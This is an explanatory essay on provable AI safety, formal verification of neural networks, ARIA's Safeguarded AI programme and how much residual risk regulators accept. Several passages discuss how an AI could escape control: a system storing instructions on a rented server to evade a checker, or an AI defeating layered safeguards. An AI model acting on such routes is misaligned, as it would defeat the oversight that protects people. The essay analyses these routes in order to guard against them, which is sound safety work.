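The guarantee may not hold if the rear car's brakes are too weak on ice, the sensors misjudge the gap, or a pedestrian runs into the road. The article accepts these limits because people call a driver safe for not causing crashes, even though someone else could still hit the car. It also concedes that such guarantees won't solve AI safety in general or stop a strongly superhuman AI from finding loopholes.

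Dickson cited self-driving cars as evidence against provable safety. They don't come with proofs that they won't crash, and he expected that engineers could at best get guarantees about rough approximations of a system's behaviour over short periods. The article doesn't really dispute this, and much of the disagreement is therefore about whether such a guarantee is worth having. For cars it probably is, because it removes one cause of crashes and leaves specific assumptions about brakes and sensors that engineers can test. Nobody has yet written rules of responsible behaviour for a general assistant that are anywhere near as exact as those for cars.

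### What has been proved about neural networks

Researchers have also proved properties of neural networks, although the networks are small and the properties modest. The most widely studied property is local robustness, which means that if a network labels a particular picture correctly, it gives the same label to every picture that is only slightly different.

The proofs often use intervals, as static analysers do, and here too the intervals don't record how values depend on each other. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives an example with two inputs, each between −1 and 1. One part of the network adds them, another subtracts the second from the first, and the next layer adds the two results. The second input cancels out, so the answer is twice the first input and lies between −2 and 2. Calculating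 with intervals gives −4 to 4, because it treats the sum and the difference as unrelated.

More precise tools track how each result depends on the original inputs. If that isn't enough, they split the problem into cases according to whether a unit's input is positive or negative, which eventually settles the question but can take far too long.

Developers of these tools compete every year on a common set of tasks. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists the networks and what the tools had to prove or refute about them.

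| Network | Parameters | Property |
|---|---:|---|
| Controller for a simplified drone | 275 | The drone remains stable |
| Estimators of how long aircraft parts will last | 60,000–262,000 | For example, the estimate stays in the expected range |
| Small image classifiers of the transformer type | 68,000–76,000 | The label stays the same if each colour value changes by at most 1/255 |
| VGG16, an older image classifier | 138 million | The label stays the same after small changes to one or more pixels |

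The tools don't solve all of these tasks. The transformer task uses unusually small networks so that the tools might solve it, and these networks label only about 60% of pictures correctly. In 2026, Vorobyov and Ilyushin reported a complete proof for one task in a set that uses larger image classifiers, with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters.

Even a robustness proof for a single picture covers far more cases than testing could. The transformers take pictures with 3,072 colour values. If each value can go up or down by one step or stay the same, there are up to 3<sup>3072</sup> versions of a picture, a number with 1,466 digits. But the proof covers only that picture and slight variations of it, so a different picture needs a new proof.

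The drone task shows how a proof can depend on an imperfect world model. To prove stability, the tools check that a certain quantity keeps falling until the system settles, as the energy of a swinging pendulum does under friction. But in this task a small neural network stands in for the drone's physics, and it was trained to imitate a two-dimensional model of a drone. A successful proof shows that the imitation is stable, but someone still has to show that a real drone behaves the same way.

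Rounding causes another gap. Many tools treat a network's numbers as exact, but computers round them. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, explain that an input very close to the boundary may violate a property on one computer setup and satisfy it on another. Hatfield-Dodds considers proofs completely irrelevant if they ignore rounding. That seems too strong for networks of this size, where rounding usually matters only near the boundary, and at least one tool in the competition accounts for it.

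Size is the more serious obstacle. Hatfield-Dodds considers a model with a few billion parameters very small, but such a model would have roughly a thousand times as many parameters as the classifier in the 2026 proof. Ladner and colleagues still call neural network verification an open problem. There is also no obvious way to write "gives good medical advice" as a limit on colour values.

### The Safeguarded AI programme

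The British research agency ARIA has funded work on guaranteed safe AI since mid-2024. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme runs until the end of 2027. Ammann's programme plan from May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, describes the original aim as showing that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would help build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through a verified gatekeeper.

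The programme has since changed direction twice. In November 2025, it cancelled a plan to fund a team developing specialized AI for the project. Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general models were improving faster than expected and would probably gain the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA moved £18 million from that work to tools for writing and checking proofs.

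The programme then made cybersecurity its main application and dropped a planned funding round for systems that control physical processes. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page explains that AI progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk models might not become openly available. Ammann, who replaced Dalrymple as director, also thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers is now less likely. Eight new projects will share £22 million to test whether AI can help prove the security of widely used software and hardware. Their goals include containing AI agents and protecting code on millions of Android devices.

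Some evidence suggests that this narrower goal is achievable. In an earlier American programme, systems with verified components such as seL4 withstood sustained attacks by professional testers, including on a crewed helicopter. Software is also much easier to model than a human body.

ARIA's earlier projects on the physical world continue, including one on drug supply chains. Its *Funded projects* also lists research on mathematical languages for world models, specifications and proofs. Researchers using these languages would still need to describe the world accurately.

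### What the software proofs of 2026 changed

In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro thought the two hardest steps were writing verified code and finding the proofs. They hoped AI would soon do both. The AI-written proofs about Signal and more than a hundred other libraries make that part of their plan much more plausible. Their claim that even the most powerful AI can't fake a proof holds only if the proof checker is correct, as the forged Collatz disproof showed.

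Those proofs have done little to solve the problem of world models. They needed models only of processors and operating systems, which engineers designed to follow written rules, and nobody has written such rules for a human cell or a crowd. The proofs also concern ordinary code, so they don't show that anyone can prove much about what a large neural network has learned.

Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to produce verified software but doesn't think this can replace work on the safety of AI itself. Building AI only as a tool that answers questions, which some people hope will avoid the problem, doesn't prevent it from being turned into an agent. A user can ask the tool for the best next action, carry it out automatically, and repeat this in a loop. Verified software around the agent can limit which machines it reaches, but not what it tries to do with the access it has.

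People still have to write the specifications. Ammann expects that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, trust will increasingly depend on the specifications and assumptions. ARIA is funding tools to help people examine them. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that an AI could find cases in which two draft specifications conflict. For the pump, it might find that one draft requires the motor to stop at a reading of −4 and the other requires it to keep running. An engineer would still have to learn what the pump is cooling before choosing between the drafts.

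## How much residual risk is acceptable?

The acceptable level of residual risk depends on the system. Regulators in established industries accept a small chance of death if an activity is useful and reducing the risk further would cost far too much. They require a lower probability of failure when one failure could kill many people. This approach works reasonably well for factories and aircraft, where people can learn from accidents. It is a poor guide for an AI system whose first serious failure might kill everyone and leave nobody to learn from it.

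### Three regions of risk

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates risks from work, divides them into three regions. Risks in the top region are unacceptable whatever the benefits, and those in the bottom region are broadly acceptable. A risk in between is tolerable only if it is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* gives these guidelines for one person's chance of death per year:

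| Who bears the risk | Unacceptable above | Broadly acceptable below |
|---|---:|---:|
| Workers | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| The public | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million |

HSE's limit for an accident that kills 50 or more people at a major industrial site is 1 in 5,000 per year. HSE based it on a political decision about the installations at a single place, Canvey Island on the Thames, whose risk ministers had judged just tolerable after improvements.

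These limits seldom decide a case, because most industries keep their risks well below them. In 1999–2000 a British construction worker's chance of dying at work was about 1 in 21,000. Public concern can also outweigh the measured risk. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, the government began licensing adventure activities, although these had caused few deaths.

HSE uses electricity to explain why people should accept small risks. Electricity kills roughly one person in a million each year, but saves many more by heating homes and running life-support machines. But HSE also believes that society rejects some risks, however unlikely, because their consequences are too extreme.

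### What "reasonably practicable" means

The test for the middle region comes from a 1949 court case, *Edwards v National Coal Board*. The owner of a mine or factory must weigh a risk against the money, time and trouble needed to reduce it, and may refuse a safety measure only if these are in "gross disproportion" to the risk. A measure can therefore be compulsory even if it costs more than its benefits are worth. According to HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, spending £1 million to save five employees from bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is not.

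For a harder case, suppose a chemical plant has a 1 in 5,000 chance each year of an accident that kills 50 people, and new valves would halve that chance for 20 years. On average they would prevent

50 × 1/10,000 × 20 = 0.1 deaths.

HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, now withdrawn, valued preventing a death at about £1.65 million in 2008. At that value, the valves' benefit would be £165,000. The guidance also mentions a suggestion that costs could be up to ten times the benefits before becoming grossly disproportionate. That factor would apply only to risks near the upper limit, and if the plant's risk were that high, the owner would have to buy the valves at any price up to £1.65 million.

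Not all judges accept this bias towards safety. *Legislation and proportionality reckoning with risk*, in the trade magazine SHP, quotes Lord Mance calling the gross disproportion test "an unjustified gloss on statutory wording". Whichever test applies, some accidents will still happen. HSE says the only way to remove a risk entirely is to stop the activity.

### One in a billion flight hours

Aviation regulators set numerical targets for each way an aircraft's systems can fail. The American regulator's guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (FAA, 2024), permits a lower probability for more severe failures. A failure that would significantly reduce safety margins may happen about once in 100,000 flight hours, and one that could kill a few people about once in ten million. A catastrophic failure, which would kill several people and usually destroy the aircraft, may happen at most about once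 in a billion hours.

The last figure goes back to the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. British officials estimated that severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours, and that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. They wanted new designs to do no worse, so they allowed one such accident in ten million hours from all systems together. To avoid adding up every risk, they assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share, one in a billion hours. *AMJ 25.1309*, an older European text, says the number 100 was chosen "arbitrarily".

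The FAA doesn't let manufacturers rely on this number alone. No single failure is allowed to be catastrophic, however unlikely, and a design whose calculated failure rate meets the target can still be unacceptable if experience suggests the failure can happen. When a system is too complex to test exhaustively, the worse its failure could be, the stricter the process developers follow. This is sensible, since testing can't establish such low failure rates, but it means nobody measures whether the software meets the target.

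### How small risks add up

If a system fails with probability *p* each time someone uses it, and the uses are independent, the chance of at least one failure in *n* uses is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

For a failure probability of one in a million, this gives:

| Uses | Chance of at least one failure |
|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% |
| 10,000,000 | 99.995% |

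How much residual risk is acceptable depends on what happens after a failure. If an app crashes once in a million uses and takes ten seconds to restart, users lose ten seconds per million uses on average, and few people would pay for anything better. But if a failure at the same rate would kill everyone, the chance of surviving a million uses is only 37%.

The same formula applies to yearly risks. A 0.1% chance of an irreversible catastrophe each year adds up to 9.5% over a century, and keeping the century's risk below 1% requires a yearly risk of about 1 in 10,000.

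Some risk can remain every year without making disaster inevitable, though. If the risk is 1% in the first year and halves every year after that, the total risk stays below 2% however long people continue. So when a loss would be irreversible, the yearly risk has to fall fast enough to keep the total low.

### Yampolskiy's argument against building it

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks it never will. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, argues that the best people can hope for is "Safer AI", and that this is not enough when humanity's existence is at stake. *Why They Disagree* (2025) reconstructs the argument he gave on a podcast, which runs roughly as follows:

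1. Guaranteeing that a superintelligent system stays safe means writing the most complex software ever without a single bug, and keeping it that way for a century or more.
2. Nobody has ever done this with complex software.
3. Formal verification can approach certainty but never reach it, especially if the system can change itself and store parts of its code elsewhere.
4. People can recover from an ordinary security failure, but there is no second chance after an existential one.

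Yampolskiy compares permanent control of such a system to a perpetual motion machine, and concludes that nobody should build one.

Step 1 is stricter than safety requires. Most bugs are harmless or just annoying, so the software only needs to be free of bugs that could lead to a catastrophe. The comparison with perpetual motion is also too strong. The laws of physics rule out every perpetual motion machine, while the theorems about programs rule out only a method that works for every program.

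The point about code stored elsewhere is harder to answer. A checker that examines each new version of a system would miss instructions the system had left on a rented server for later use. Designers would also have to control what the system can write to other machines, which is difficult if its job involves using the internet.

However, Yampolskiy's case holds even if failure isn't certain, as long as the remaining risk is too high for the stakes or nobody can show that it is low enough. Nautilus' *Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette* similarly argues that probabilistic confidence is unacceptable here and that developers should have to prove safety before release. But the article also says that people have only probabilistic confidence in mathematical proofs. Taken literally, its standard would therefore rule out all evidence, so even a very cautious person has to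 decide what probability of failure is low enough.

### Replies to Yampolskiy

Yampolskiy's argument for demanding certainty depends on there being no second chance after an AI failure. A common reply is that the same demand would have prevented most useful technology, including electricity and aircraft. That is true, but engineers were able to learn from early aircraft crashes, which killed thousands of people, and make later aircraft safer. The reply works only if people could also recover from an AI failure, which is one of the main points in dispute.

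Refusing to build a system has downsides too. Suppose advanced AI could prevent 1% of the roughly 60 million deaths in the world each year. Delaying it by a year would lead to about 600,000 more deaths. If the delay gave researchers time to reduce the chance of a catastrophe that would kill all eight billion people by 1 in 13,000, it would save about as many lives on average as were lost to the delay. A larger reduction would justify the delay, even without counting future generations. But never building the system would mean another 600,000 deaths every year, and if only one developer refuses, a less careful one may build it instead.

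Others hope to lower the risk with several layers of safeguards. Three independent layers that each fail once in 100 attempts would fail together once in a million. But an AI system clever enough to get past the first layer may well get past the others. If its chance of defeating each later layer is then 50%, all three fail once in 400 attempts. Layers still help in this example, but anyone who assumed they were independent would underestimate the risk by a factor of 2,500.

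Disagreement about how much residual risk is acceptable is partly about facts, such as how likely a catastrophe is and whether safeguards would fail together. It is also about values, since people who give more weight to future generations will accept less risk to get the benefits sooner.

### Could safety work make the catastrophe worse?

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, describe a rock climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet up and asks for chalk, which would help her climb higher but wouldn't prevent the fall. Giving her the chalk would be wrong, because a fall from four feet might break a few bones, while one from higher up could kill her. The three philosophers argue that AI safety measures may be like the chalk. Their argument has four premises:

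- **Certain failure:** a safety failure will happen. (They count an event that directly kills at least 10,000 people.)
- **Getting worse:** the more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse they expect the result to be.
- **Comparison:** safety measures raise the expected power of AI at the first failure.
- **Common decency:** people shouldn't do something if they expect it to make things worse.

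Cappelen and colleagues present an argument that people shouldn't make AI safer. They treat it as a puzzle, and invite readers who dislike the conclusion to decide which premise to reject.

The first premise is the weakest. Suppose a system without safeguards is certain to fail and kill 10,000 people. If safeguards cut the chance of failure to 20% but let the system grow until a failure would kill 40,000, the expected number of deaths falls to 8,000. The safeguards are worthwhile here even though they make a failure deadlier.

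Cappelen and colleagues reply that safety would have to improve faster than danger grows, which they think is unlikely. Safeguards depend on fallible people and devices. Safety also needs increasing precision, while a powerful system can do damage almost at random. Even if safety usually stays ahead, it might briefly fall behind. These are good reasons to worry, but they don't make failure certain.

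The comparison premise is plausible for some measures. An owner may give a trusted AI agent access to more machines, so a failure could spread further. But other measures limit a system's power directly, such as keeping it off the internet. The philosophers give the example of handles fixed to the rock, which would make climbing easier but also let the climber slow her fall. They accept that such handles might be a great idea.

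The argument also concentrates on the first failure, which matters most if that failure stops developers from going further. If they carry on after a small disaster, leaving out safety measures may just add a small disaster to the large one. Cappelen and colleagues discuss a terrorist who plans to destroy a village, a town and a city. If nobody can save the town or the city, people should still save the village, even though the first successful attack will then be a worse one. They answer that AI catastrophe isn't certain in this way, and that losing the village might lead the town to protect itself. But the second answer assumes that protection can prevent a disaster, and if it can, people might do better to install it before the first one.

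The argument is therefore a useful warning about safety measures that mainly encourage people to build more powerful systems, but it doesn't show that safety work is harmful in general. Someone who accepts all four premises also has a reason to stop building such systems, and the philosophers mention a ban on some kinds of AI research as a possible consequence.

### Numerical limits for AI

Existing safety rules would be extremely strict if applied to human extinction. HSE's withdrawn guidance extends the limit for 50 deaths by assuming that an accident with ten times as many deaths should be ten times as rare. For eight billion deaths, this would allow one catastrophe in about 800 billion years. This is only an illustration, because HSE meant the limit for industrial sites.

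In 2025 Max Tegmark, who co-wrote the plan for hardware that runs only proved programs, and three students at MIT suggested that AI developers estimate the probability that people will lose control of the most advanced AI. They call this probability the Compton constant, after the physicist Arthur Compton. According to a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck, Compton would have stopped work on the atomic bomb if the chance of it destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million. Hans Bethe, who worked on the calculations of that risk, later denied that there had ever been such a probability, because the calculations had shown that the bomb could not ignite the atmosphere.

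Bethe's confidence came from well-tested physics, and there is no comparable theory of what a highly capable AI system will do. Counting failures won't help either, because by the 3/*n* rule it would take about three million years without a catastrophe to show that the risk is below one in a million a year. Engineers can sometimes calculate the risk of a rare accident from the failure rates of a machine's parts, but only if they know the important ways the machine can fail. The FAA considers it infeasible at present to calculate even the probability of a crew's mistakes.

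Developers and regulators have therefore mostly set limits on what a model can do, such as how much it could help someone make a biological weapon. Developers who sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, commit to defining measurable levels for each serious risk. They must base these levels on a model's capabilities, but they don't have to estimate probabilities. Outsiders can test some of these capabilities, so a capability limit is easier to check than a one-in-a-million limit on risk. But it doesn't establish how likely a catastrophe is, and a test may miss something the model can do.

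### Risks that nobody chose

All these rules assume that someone weighs a risk and decides to accept it. But organizations often live with a known flaw because they haven't had time to fix it. *After Cheap Discovery* (Sistany, 2026) argues that this is becoming the main problem in software security, now that AI has made flaws much easier to find. Anthropic's backlog of reported vulnerabilities, most of them without a known patch, fits this description.

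Sistany cites figures from the telecommunications company Verizon showing that in 2025 organizations fully fixed 26% of the vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time for a complete fix rose from 32 days to 43. Yet the security company Qualys found that when teams did close a case, they still took a median of nine days. The number of cases rose 78%, from about 296 million to 527 million. Teams apparently worked as fast as before but fixed a smaller share of the flaws.

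These figures describe organizations installing patches that usually already exist. Nobody publishes the share of known flaws that software makers fix before releasing a product. AI can write patches too, but Sistany thinks the slower steps are checking that a repair breaks nothing else, adapting it to older versions and getting customers to install it. He presents this as a hypothesis, because he knows of no published breakdown of the costs.

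The flaws that remain are probably more likely to affect a program's whole design, because teams tend to fix the easier ones first. An attacker who stole a company's list of unfixed flaws would also know where to attack.

Some rule-makers now accept that organizations can't fix every vulnerability quickly. In June 2026 CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, ordered federal agencies to fix the most dangerous vulnerabilities within three days. Agencies may leave the least urgent ones until the next major upgrade of the affected system, with no fixed date. Sistany thinks this is right because agencies would ignore an order to fix everything promptly. But CISA's priorities depend partly on how easily attackers can exploit a vulnerability, and AI may make a low-priority one easier to exploit before the upgrade.

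Security certificates can also rest on outdated assumptions about attackers. Under the international Common Criteria scheme, a product with known flaws can pass if exploiting them would take more time and expertise than attackers are assumed to have. A cheap AI model can supply both, but the scheme doesn't require a new assessment when attacks become easier.

Sistany wants companies to report how many known flaws they fixed before each release, and to have a named person accept the rest in writing, with a date for reconsidering them. Leaving a flaw unfixed would then be a deliberate decision. But companies would also have a reason to search less thoroughly, since one that finds ten flaws and fixes nine looks better than one that finds a thousand and fixes eight hundred. CISA reduces this problem by receiving data about federal systems automatically, so it can see if an agency stops looking.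 No regulator can similarly see what software makers know about their own products.
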